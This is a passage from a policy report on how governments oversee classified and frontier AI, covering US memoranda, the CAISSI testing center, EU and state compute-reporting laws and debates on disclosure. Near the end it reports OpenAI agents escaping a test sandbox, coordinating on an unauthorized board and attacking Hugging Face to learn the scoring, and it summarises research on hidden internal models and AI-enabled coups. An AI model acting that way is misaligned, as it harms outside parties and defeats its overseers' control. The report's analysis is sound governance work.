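A second list covered "high-impact" uses, which agencies could continue with safeguards. It included labeling someone a suspected terrorist and designing or managing certain sensitive nuclear materials. Before using AI for these purposes, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators. The agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year at a time, and department heads had to publish the number of waivers annually.

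Each agency also had to send the president's national security adviser a yearly inventory of its high-impact uses. The inventory would have helped overseers learn what exists, but the framework didn't require agencies to give it to Congress. It did require agencies' privacy officers to describe the waivers in reports they already sent to lawmakers.

Agencies had until April 2025 to adopt the safeguards, four months before Los Alamos announced that o3 was running on a classified network. If the model significantly influenced work on plutonium, the laboratory may have had to assess and list that use. It isn't publicly known whether the laboratory did so.

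The 2024 rules almost certainly no longer apply. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance." It doesn't name the framework, but the framework was guidance issued under Biden's memorandum.

Trump's memorandum sets broader principles. It forbids agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. It also calls for testing and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for civil liberties. It doesn't list high-impact uses or require an inventory.

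Officials had 90 days, until September 3, to write a more specific policy on governing AI in national security systems, including what agencies must report, and to issue a classified annex. No such policy appears to have been published. Officials may have finished one and kept it secret, or they may have missed the deadline.

No public presidential order therefore imposes the bans that went beyond existing law. An agency may have kept some in its own rules, and the new policy could restore others. The memorandum also orders a plan for high-security AI computing facilities, so there may soon be more classified AI to inspect.

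The same agencies that use the systems will help write the rules for them. The White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, are jointly responsible for the policy. A companion memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), sets out how that committee works and the NSA director's role as national manager for these systems. The NSA also has a large part in the secret testing framework for commercial models and reportedly uses one of those models, Mythos. It has the expertise for these roles, but an outside inspector would have no stake in the results.

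Commentators disagree about the new approach. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only lip service to constitutional rights. Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), considers it together with the June 2 order on AI security and sees a more careful administration than in 2025. The two views are partly about different things. The government has become more cautious about what advanced models can do, but it has given outsiders fewer written rules for judging its own use of them. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI was leaving Americans exposed.

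### The federal testing center

The Commerce Department has a small center whose researchers can evaluate frontier models. It was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). When it was first renamed, its tasks included voluntary agreements with developers and "unclassified evaluations" of AI, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It therefore had no general power to inspect models on classified networks, although it works with defense and intelligence agencies.

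Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people in the field rate the center's technical staff among the best in Washington. The staff include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. The center's weakness is that nobody in the government or at the AI companies is legally required to follow its advice. It seems to have tested Anthropic's newest models days before the Commerce Department forced them offline in June 2026, and to have had little influence on that decision.

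The center is also short of money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million. Estimates of the British counterpart's budget range from almost six to about eight times the center's $10 million.

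The center's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months. The head of the center's parent institute is now acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

In June the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing its assessments of leading models. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, attributes this account to several unnamed people. Testing continued, according to Transformer's sources, so the center could still find problems in a model but could no longer tell the public about them. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

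CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. On November 8 the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former government officials, reported that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center.

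The move has a serious argument in its favor. The center had good researchers, but their findings barely affected decisions, which a White House official blamed on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Staff who work near the president's advisers might be heard before a decision, and the center might get more money. Kratsios told Congress in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources."

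Critics worry that officials could soften or hide findings that embarrass the president or the AI industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argues that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter to keep decisions secret and under its own control. An informal arrangement makes interference with findings harder to detect, since there may be no written record of who asked for a change.

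The center was never fully independent, as the removal of Burns showed. Reporting to the White House might still give its work more influence inside the government. For the public, the ban on publishing matters more, because without the reports it cannot compare the center's findings with what officials do. AI companies have also begun to invite outside evaluators, but a company can limit their access or end the arrangement.

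### Senator Warner and the Mythos test

The public sometimes learns about classified AI from lawmakers' remarks. On June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner told the Senate Banking Committee that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he had heard this from NSA head General Joshua Rudd. According to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release, and social media users then spread the quotation without that context.

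The remark is second-hand, and the best available account is milder. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an unnamed US official confirmed that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested the model on highly sensitive government systems. Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, the official said, but that doesn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

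Warner was well placed to hear about the test because he is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. At Rudd's confirmation hearing that January, Warner thanked the general for recently meeting with him (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2026). Few senators have that kind of contact with the agency. The Constitution also protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in a hearing, though the Senate can discipline a member who reveals secrets.

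Warner's one sentence led an official to confirm anonymously that the test had happened. The public didn't learn which systems had flaws, how serious the flaws were or whether anyone had fixed them. Warner may know more than he can say. Because neither he nor the official released results, outsiders can't tell whether he exaggerated the findings or the official played them down.

### Two House members ask for a briefing

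On October 28, 2026, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, wrote to Trump about his reported use of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Press reports said Trump had spent hours with Grok at a meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025 and had asked how Venezuelans would react to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. US forces captured Maduro weeks later.

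The letter also raised two military incidents, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. In one, a US strike on an Iranian elementary school killed 123 children, and the lawmakers cited allegations that reliance on AI contributed to the strike. In the other, the military misidentified a ship and prepared to intercept it, and the lawmakers cited reporting that AI was involved in the error. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) points out that neither case establishes a role for Grok, and that no evidence shows the chatbot determined the Maduro operation.

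Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing by November 11. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* reports that they asked whether staff could enter classified information into chatbots, whether AI companies could read or train on the chatbot conversations, and whether anyone had logged and audited the conversations. They also asked about earlier security incidents.

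The only known answer came from a White House official, who told Politico that the administration preserves all the records the law requires. No later reply appears to be public, and there is no report that the briefing took place.

The two lawmakers had little power to compel an answer, because members of the minority party can't normally issue a subpoena on their own. Their committees also don't have primary responsibility for the military or intelligence agencies, so the lawmakers had to begin with press reports. The armed services and intelligence committees are better placed to ask what the models did before the strike. If those committees have already received an answer in a closed session, they may not be free to say so.

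## Laws that require reporting on training compute and their exemptions

Lawmakers would depend less on press reports if AI developers had to tell the government about their computing. An order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required some US developers to report very large training runs and clusters, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) now have laws that apply to developers that use more than a certain amount of training compute.

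All four of these laws impose duties on a developer once its model passes a compute threshold. Only the EU law requires the developer to tell a regulator how much compute it used. A Californian company that trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP must publish its safety rules, but it doesn't have to disclose that figure.

| Measure | Trigger | What developers must report | To whom | What becomes public | What is exempt |
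|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | A training run above 10^26 FLOP, or a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s | Training plans, protection of model weights, safety tests; each cluster's location and computing power | Commerce Department | Normally nothing | No exemption for defense work |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | That the model has passed the threshold; serious incidents; on request, compute, training time and energy | The EU's AI Office | A list of the models; a summary of each model's training data | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes; research before release |
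| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Safety rules; a report on each new model | Risks from lawful federal activity; duties that conflict with a federal contract |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus ownership and contact details | An office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, plus a list of large developers | Risks from lawful federal activity; academic research; a state computing consortium |
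| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York | Emergency management agency and attorney general | As in New York, plus a redacted audit | Risks from lawful federal activity |

### The US order of 2023

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from two groups. Companies developing powerful general-purpose models had to describe their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected them and how the models performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models on it.

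Until Commerce chose its own limits, the duties for models began above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The duty for clusters began at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP/s, for machines in one data center with fast links between them. That is about 100,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent of its peak, such a cluster would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days:

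10^26 ÷ (0.40 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds

A cluster a third as large could do the same run in about three months. Its owner would have had to report the run but not the cluster.

The limit was also too high to cover the best-known government machines. El Capitan's chips have a combined 16-bit peak of about 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, less than half the limit, and Venado's have about 2.5 × 10^18. The original Colossus, with 200,000 chips, was well above the limit.

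In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter on the training runs and clusters they planned for the next six months, then answered the bureau's questions within 30 days. The bureau dropped the condition that a cluster had to be in one data center, so it would have been harder to avoid reporting by spreading chips across neighboring buildings. But it did not specify which number format to use when measuring a cluster's computing speed, and a cluster of 60,000 H100s would have been below the limit with 16-bit numbers and above it with 8-bit ones.

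The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, all of them large. The public would have learned little from the reports because the Defense Production Act, the rule's legal basis, forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense.

In January 2024 the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models, and it received some answers. It has presumably kept them, but they are not public.

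The permanent rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Trump revoked the underlying order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and no final rule appears to have followed. His own order of June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation and a test of hacking ability instead of compute. But the Defense Production Act still lets a president demand information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," so a later president could probably bring the reports back without a new law.

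### Why no current law covers clusters

Of the measures in the table, only the 2023 order required reports on clusters themselves. The EU law covers the compute used to train a model, and the state laws cover models and their developers. Neither the EU law nor the state laws would require a company to report a cluster it had built but not yet used.

The EU's energy efficiency rules require owners of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use to a European database every year. That threshold is low enough to cover a site with a few hundred H100s. But owners don't have to report how many AI chips they have or what they use them for, and the rules exempt data centers used only for defense or civil protection.

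In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made cluster operators identify any customer who rented enough computing to train a very large model, but the governor vetoed it. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI similarly told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring US cloud companies to report foreigners who trained large models on their machines.

### The European Union's threshold

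The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk," meaning models that roughly match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This total includes later stages such as fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data.

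The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice may come before training ends. The developer can argue that its model is less risky than passing the threshold suggests. The Commission can also apply the same rules to a model trained with less compute if it is unusually capable or widely used.

Whether DeepSeek's larger V4 model exceeds the threshold may depend on what counts as training. By the earlier calculation, its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3 percent below the threshold. If the later stages count and took at least a thirtieth as much compute as pretraining, the model exceeds it. An outsider cannot determine this from the published parameter and token counts alone. The state laws set a threshold ten times higher, so they almost certainly do not cover the model, even though DeepSeek places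 it only months behind the frontier.

The notification must contain evidence that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means an estimate of its compute. Developers must also keep technical documentation of the training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand this documentation.

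The energy figure could help the office check the compute figure. For example, a Grok 4-sized run on H100s would use about 450 gigawatt-hours over 90 days. If a developer reported that much energy but only a fifth of that run's compute, the developer would have to explain the difference. The comparison is rough because hardware and efficiency vary, but outside researchers rarely have either figure.

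The documentation would give the office a model's training compute and the length of its training run, which are two of the four facts in a full account of a model. It does not have to include the name of the cluster or the amount of hardware now serving users. Officials must also protect any trade secrets they receive. The public gets a list of the models with systemic risk and a short summary of each model's training data, like the one for Astra.

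These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU therefore has the strongest legal right to learn a commercial model's training compute, but the public depends on the office to use that right well.

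### One model with civilian and classified customers

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by private companies or government agencies. This exclusion does not cover systems that are also sold or used for other purposes.

Suppose a European company sells a chatbot to the public and installs a copy of the same model on Asgard, the French military's classified supercomputer. The company must document the model because it also has civilian customers, and the AI Office can ask how much compute the company used to train it. But the EU AI Act doesn't cover the defense ministry's own system on Asgard or what soldiers do with it, so the office could learn nothing about the model's military use.

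A version sold only to the military is harder to classify. The law distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model plus whatever makes it usable, such as a chat interface. The exclusion refers only to systems, so on a literal reading a military-only model would still need documentation. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. No court appears to have decided the question.

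A 2020 ruling by the EU's top court gives some support for reading the AI Act's exclusion narrowly. The court ruled that telecom companies remained under EU privacy law even when a government made them hand over data for national security. But the privacy law in that case did not have as explicit an exclusion, so the ruling may not help much.

Secretly retraining an ordinary model would create few legal duties in any case. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Further training on a few billion tokens of classified text would use far less than that.

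Most classified AI in the United States falls outside EU law because nobody places it on the European market. If the underlying model is also sold in Europe, as GPT-6 Astra is, the law covers only the commercial version.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with more members than the EU, has a separate treaty on AI with even broader exemptions. Its 2024 Framework Convention does not cover national defense. Countries do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty has no compute threshold and does not require reports on computing clusters.

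### The three state laws

California enacted the first of these laws, *Senate Bill No. 53*, in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When the developer releases a model, it must also publish a report with the release date, languages, intended uses and a summary of its risk assessments. The law does not require the report to include the model's training compute, the cluster it was trained on or the energy used.

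New York's governor signed a rather different law in December 2025, then replaced most of it in March 2026 with a text that closely follows California's (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026, becoming the first state to require an annual audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

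Crowell argues in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the three states' laws reach any developer whose models are available to users there, and therefore nearly every major developer in the world. Crowell also reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

A developer could avoid these duties by claiming that it trained its model with just under 10^26 FLOP, and outsiders would struggle to disprove this if the developer withheld its hardware and training time. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's law every year and consider whether people other than the developer can verify which developers the law covers.

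The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have registered. A company's presence on the list will show that it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. This adds almost nothing to what is known about a model like Astra, because every estimate in the earlier range was already above that threshold.

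The New York office can require more reporting or publication by rule, without a new law, if it finds that this would promote safety and transparency. It could probably use this power to require developers to report training compute, although a developer might challenge such a rule in court.

### Redactions and reports on internal use

In all three states, developers can redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer makes the first decision about what to redact. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

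Illinois adds a check on those decisions. In the version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to the unredacted documents. The audits begin in 2028. A developer can make the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and forbid notes, but it cannot tie payment to the result. It must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. State officials also receive a redacted copy, so the auditor may know more than the government does. (Legislators may have changed details before the governor signed the bill.)

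An Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows the law and its own safety framework. Neither has to include training compute, so the auditor has little reason to verify it, except perhaps to confirm that the law applies. An auditor without a security clearance could not inspect classified work.

Companies often use a model internally before they release it, and may never release some models. In all three states, a large developer must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This is the closest the state laws come to covering a model that the public doesn't know exists. But the summaries concern risk, so a developer could write one without giving the model's size or where it runs.

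The summaries are also secret, and all three states exempt them from their public records laws. New York's exemption refers to the wrong section of its own act, probably by mistake, which could give someone who requests the summaries an argument in court. An earlier version of the California bill would have made internal risk assessments public, but amendments replaced this with confidential summaries, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

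Developers must also report serious accidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. This matters for secret clusters because a foreign spy could copy the weights from a data center without the developer having to tell the state. The revoked federal order did require companies to report who held the weights and how they protected them.

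### How the states treat federal work

The three states can do little about the Pentagon's AI because their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude lawful activity of the federal government. If the military lawfully used a model to choose targets, the developer would not have to include the danger from that use in its risk assessments. The exclusion does not obviously cover a model that escapes control on a military network or is stolen from one, since neither event is a lawful federal activity.

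California's law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. For example, a company that supplies a heavily modified model to an intelligence agency would normally have to publish a report on the new version, because giving a model to a third party for its use counts as deployment. If the company's contract with the agency forbids publication, the contract prevails. New York's act has no such clause, and neither do the main sections of the Illinois bill. A company in either state would have to rely on redactions for national security or argue that federal secrecy law overrides the state's.

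New York and Illinois define a developer as a private person or a nongovernmental organization, so their laws don't cover federal agencies that train their own models. California's act doesn't define the term. The private contractors that run Los Alamos and Livermore could count as developers, but the Constitution would probably stop a state from regulating their weapons work.

New York also exempts academic research at its universities and Empire AI, a consortium with state funding that runs a cluster for university researchers. That exemption is unrelated to national security, and Empire AI is far less likely than a large company to train a model above 10^26 FLOP.

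### Congress and federal preemption

Congress could replace the state laws with one national standard, or cancel them without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told officials to draft a federal law that would override many of those laws, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and no court is known to have blocked any of the three state laws.

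The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to take part in a Department of Energy testing program. Developers would have to give the department information about training on request, and could not release a model without complying. The department has staff who understand large clusters, but it also uses the companies' models.

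When the governor of Illinois signed his state's law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar, the Daily Herald reported. By early December, Congress did not appear to have passed any law that required reports on training compute or overrode the state laws.

All three states can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on reporting safety incidents instead of the state's own. The Illinois bill allows this only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

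## The case for disclosure, the case for secrecy and confidential alternatives

No law now in force requires developers to tell the public how much compute they used to train a model, and only the EU requires them to tell a regulator. Whether governments should ask for more depends on how much overseers could learn from the figures and how much rivals or thieves could. Much recent research looks for ways to give the information only to overseers.

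### Why overseers want compute data

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare computing with the other two inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, so governments can do little to control either. AI chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. A cluster of thousands of them is easy to detect, its owner can deny people access to it, and engineers can measure its capacity.

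A government that knows who holds the large clusters can list the organizations able to train a leading model. Ownership doesn't show who rents the chips, so Sastry and colleagues also discuss making cloud companies identify their customers and report heavy use. Those companies already count each customer's chip-hours for billing, which doesn't require seeing the customer's model or data.

Heim and Koessler (2024) also argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a company can estimate the compute for a large training run before it begins, because the run is so expensive that the company plans it in detail. Nobody can test the model or count its users yet. A regulator who hears about the run in advance can ask how the company will protect the weights during training.

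The connection between compute and danger is looser. According to Heim and Koessler, more compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more risk. All of these relationships are loose, and they call training compute "only a very crude proxy for risk." They would use it as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, then choose safeguards based on tests of the model.

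### Efficiency gains and Hooker's objection

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that compute thresholds work even as a filter. She notes that no government has justified its choice of threshold, whether 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and that some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, occur in models far below either threshold. Small models also regularly outperform much larger ones. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which easily outperforms Falcon 180B, a model with more than twenty times as many parameters.

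That example is weaker evidence against compute as a measure than the parameter counts suggest. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B's developers used about 3.5 trillion. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. The filter still clearly failed, since Falcon used about five times as much compute.

Later evidence supports Hooker on the speed of change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and estimates that yearly reduction at a factor of 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, using a method it describes as "quite unreliable."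 The next table shows how the compute needed to train a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would fall over three years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Training compute after three years | Power for 90 days on H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 MW |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.2 MW |
| 10 times | 10^23 FLOP | 0.04 MW |

Even at the slowest rate, the run falls far below the threshold in the three state laws and below the roughly 10 megawatts at which satellite images become useful. A fixed threshold can still cover the leading developers, because they use the same gains to train larger models, but it misses everyone who reaches today's frontier a few years late.

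*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds the same split. At the frontier, higher training compute explains 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance. Among smaller models, some developers are up to 61 times more efficient than others. The frontier result uses scores on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, so it may not hold for hacking or biology. Still, the paper suggests that compute figures are a good guide to which developers lead, but that low compute is weak evidence that a small developer is harmless. DeepSeek is a difficult case for anyone who relies on compute figures, because it places its V4 model only months behind the frontier.

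*The Closing Window* (2026) states that thresholds work only if an advanced model needs a large, monitored cluster and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Training spread over many small clusters would break the first condition. Possible remedies include limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic between sites. Each would bring more ordinary computing under surveillance.

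Hooker's critique is stronger against thresholds than against disclosure. A misplaced threshold leaves the overseer unaware of the models below it, but if developers report the actual amount of compute they used, the overseer can compare it with each model's test scores and notice when the relationship changes. Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one that moves each year with the distribution of new models, and with an index of several measures. Her proposal would also require someone to collect the figures. She also wants governments to define which operations count toward the FLOP total, since developers could exploit a vague rule to manipulate the numbers they report.

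### Computing outside the final training run

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, the developer improves it with selected examples, human ratings or problems whose answers a computer can check. Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much. The highest figure they knew of was about 14 percent, excluding one small robotics model.

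That reason soon stopped applying. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because new post-training methods gave a better return. By a rough estimate, those methods let a developer use a tenth of the pretraining compute and get the same performance. For illustration, Epoch AI compares a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train with an equally good one that costs $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. It also cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that began at 1 percent of pretraining compute would match it in eight months.

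Heim and Koessler's practical objection remains more convincing. Many companies fine-tune other people's models, often repeatedly, and a duty to report every version would overwhelm a regulator with reports. The EU's rule, which counts the original developer's post-training but ignores most small modifications by others, is a reasonable compromise. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6. Brockman's remark about more than 100,000 GPUs is consistent with that, but OpenAI hasn't published the figure needed to check this.

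Even a full count of both stages would leave out most of a developer's research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared spending on final training runs with all spending on research computing at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, 9.6 percent of it on the runs that produced its released models. The shares at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest of the money went to experiments, artificial training data and models the companies never released. Because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, the final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending.

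The other gap in training-compute thresholds is inference, because a model can often do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. The philosopher Toby Ord warns in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a developer could use this to raise a model below a threshold to the level of models above it. In an example from Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at inference. Ord notes that this has limits, since a model of GPT-4's level might make little use of 100,000 times more inference. But he sees no easy fix, because a threshold that included inference would depend on how each customer used the model.

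Heavy inference is expensive, which may limit such use to a few visible companies, though perhaps only briefly. In a reply to Ord's work on these costs, Epoch AI argues that the price of reaching a given capability falls rapidly.

Ansari rates twenty methods for overseeing inference and finds that companies already sell or use the basic technology for fifteen. None of them is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. An agency with a copy of the weights on a classified network fits that description, so technical controls at the developer won't help, and an overseer would need legal access to the agency's records.

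For commercial developers, the most useful report would give the company's total computing capacity and roughly how it is divided among training, experiments and inference. The 2023 US executive order required companies to report total capacity. A single FLOP figure for a released model is easier to collect, but it covers a shrinking share of the company's chip use.

### Models used only inside a company

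A company can use its best model for months before the public knows about it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues say they think companies will have a growing incentive to keep their strongest systems for their own AI research, where each model helps build the next. They warn that a model with goals its developers didn't intend could get broad access to the company's systems and use it to influence how its successors are trained. They also warn that a company could pull so far ahead, without outsiders noticing, that it gained power no one had agreed to give it.

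Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar discuss the second danger in more detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who may refuse. AI that can do their work removes that obstacle. A leader might build systems that obey only him, a developer might hide a secret loyalty in a model that others then adopt, or a small group might have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking or strategy. Secrecy matters most in the last case, because people who don't know a capability exists can't ask who controls it.

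The hardware makes the idea less far-fetched than it sounds. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 160,000 H100s for 90 days. When it ends, the owner can use the same chips to run the model. If they reach 10 percent of their 16-bit peak and each copy of a 100-billion-parameter model writes 50 tokens a second, the cluster could run:

160,000 × (9.89 × 10^13) ÷ (2 × 10^11 × 50) ≈ 1.6 million copies

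A model ten times larger would still allow about 160,000 copies. Whether that many copies could replace an organization's staff depends on how reliable they are over long tasks. The argument is about a possibility to prepare for, and neither paper shows that today's models are good enough to run a coup.

Compute data would help officials notice computing capacity that a company hasn't accounted for. If a company reports a huge cluster but sells far less AI service than the cluster could supply, an official has a reason to ask what the rest is used for. The use may be routine, since experiments take most of the research budget. But to learn whether an internal model has dangerous abilities or unusual permissions, the official would need test results and a description of who can use the model and for what. The quarterly summaries of internal risk under the state laws come closer to providing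 this information than any FLOP count.

### The incidents at OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. They were supposed to be isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

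A report on the training compute of the models would have changed nothing. It would have confirmed that OpenAI had powerful models, which everyone knew. Nor would the attack have stood out in the company's use of its clusters. If all 1,200 agents had written 50 tokens a second for three days, on the same hypothetical model, they would have used:

1,200 × 50 × 259,200 seconds × (2 × 10^11) ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

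One H100 can do that much training computation in 90 days. Agents read more than they write, so the true figure may have been much higher. Even a hundred times as much computation would be 3 percent of the EU's threshold for a single training run.

Information about internal use might have helped prevent the attack. If OpenAI had been required to tell an outside expert which models it was testing, with what tools and behind what barriers, the expert could have asked whether the barriers worked. Even that might not have been enough, because OpenAI's own engineers presumably believed the barriers worked.

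A duty on developers to report incidents would have come too late in this case. The attack on Hugging Face took place on July 11–13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, four days after the disclosure.

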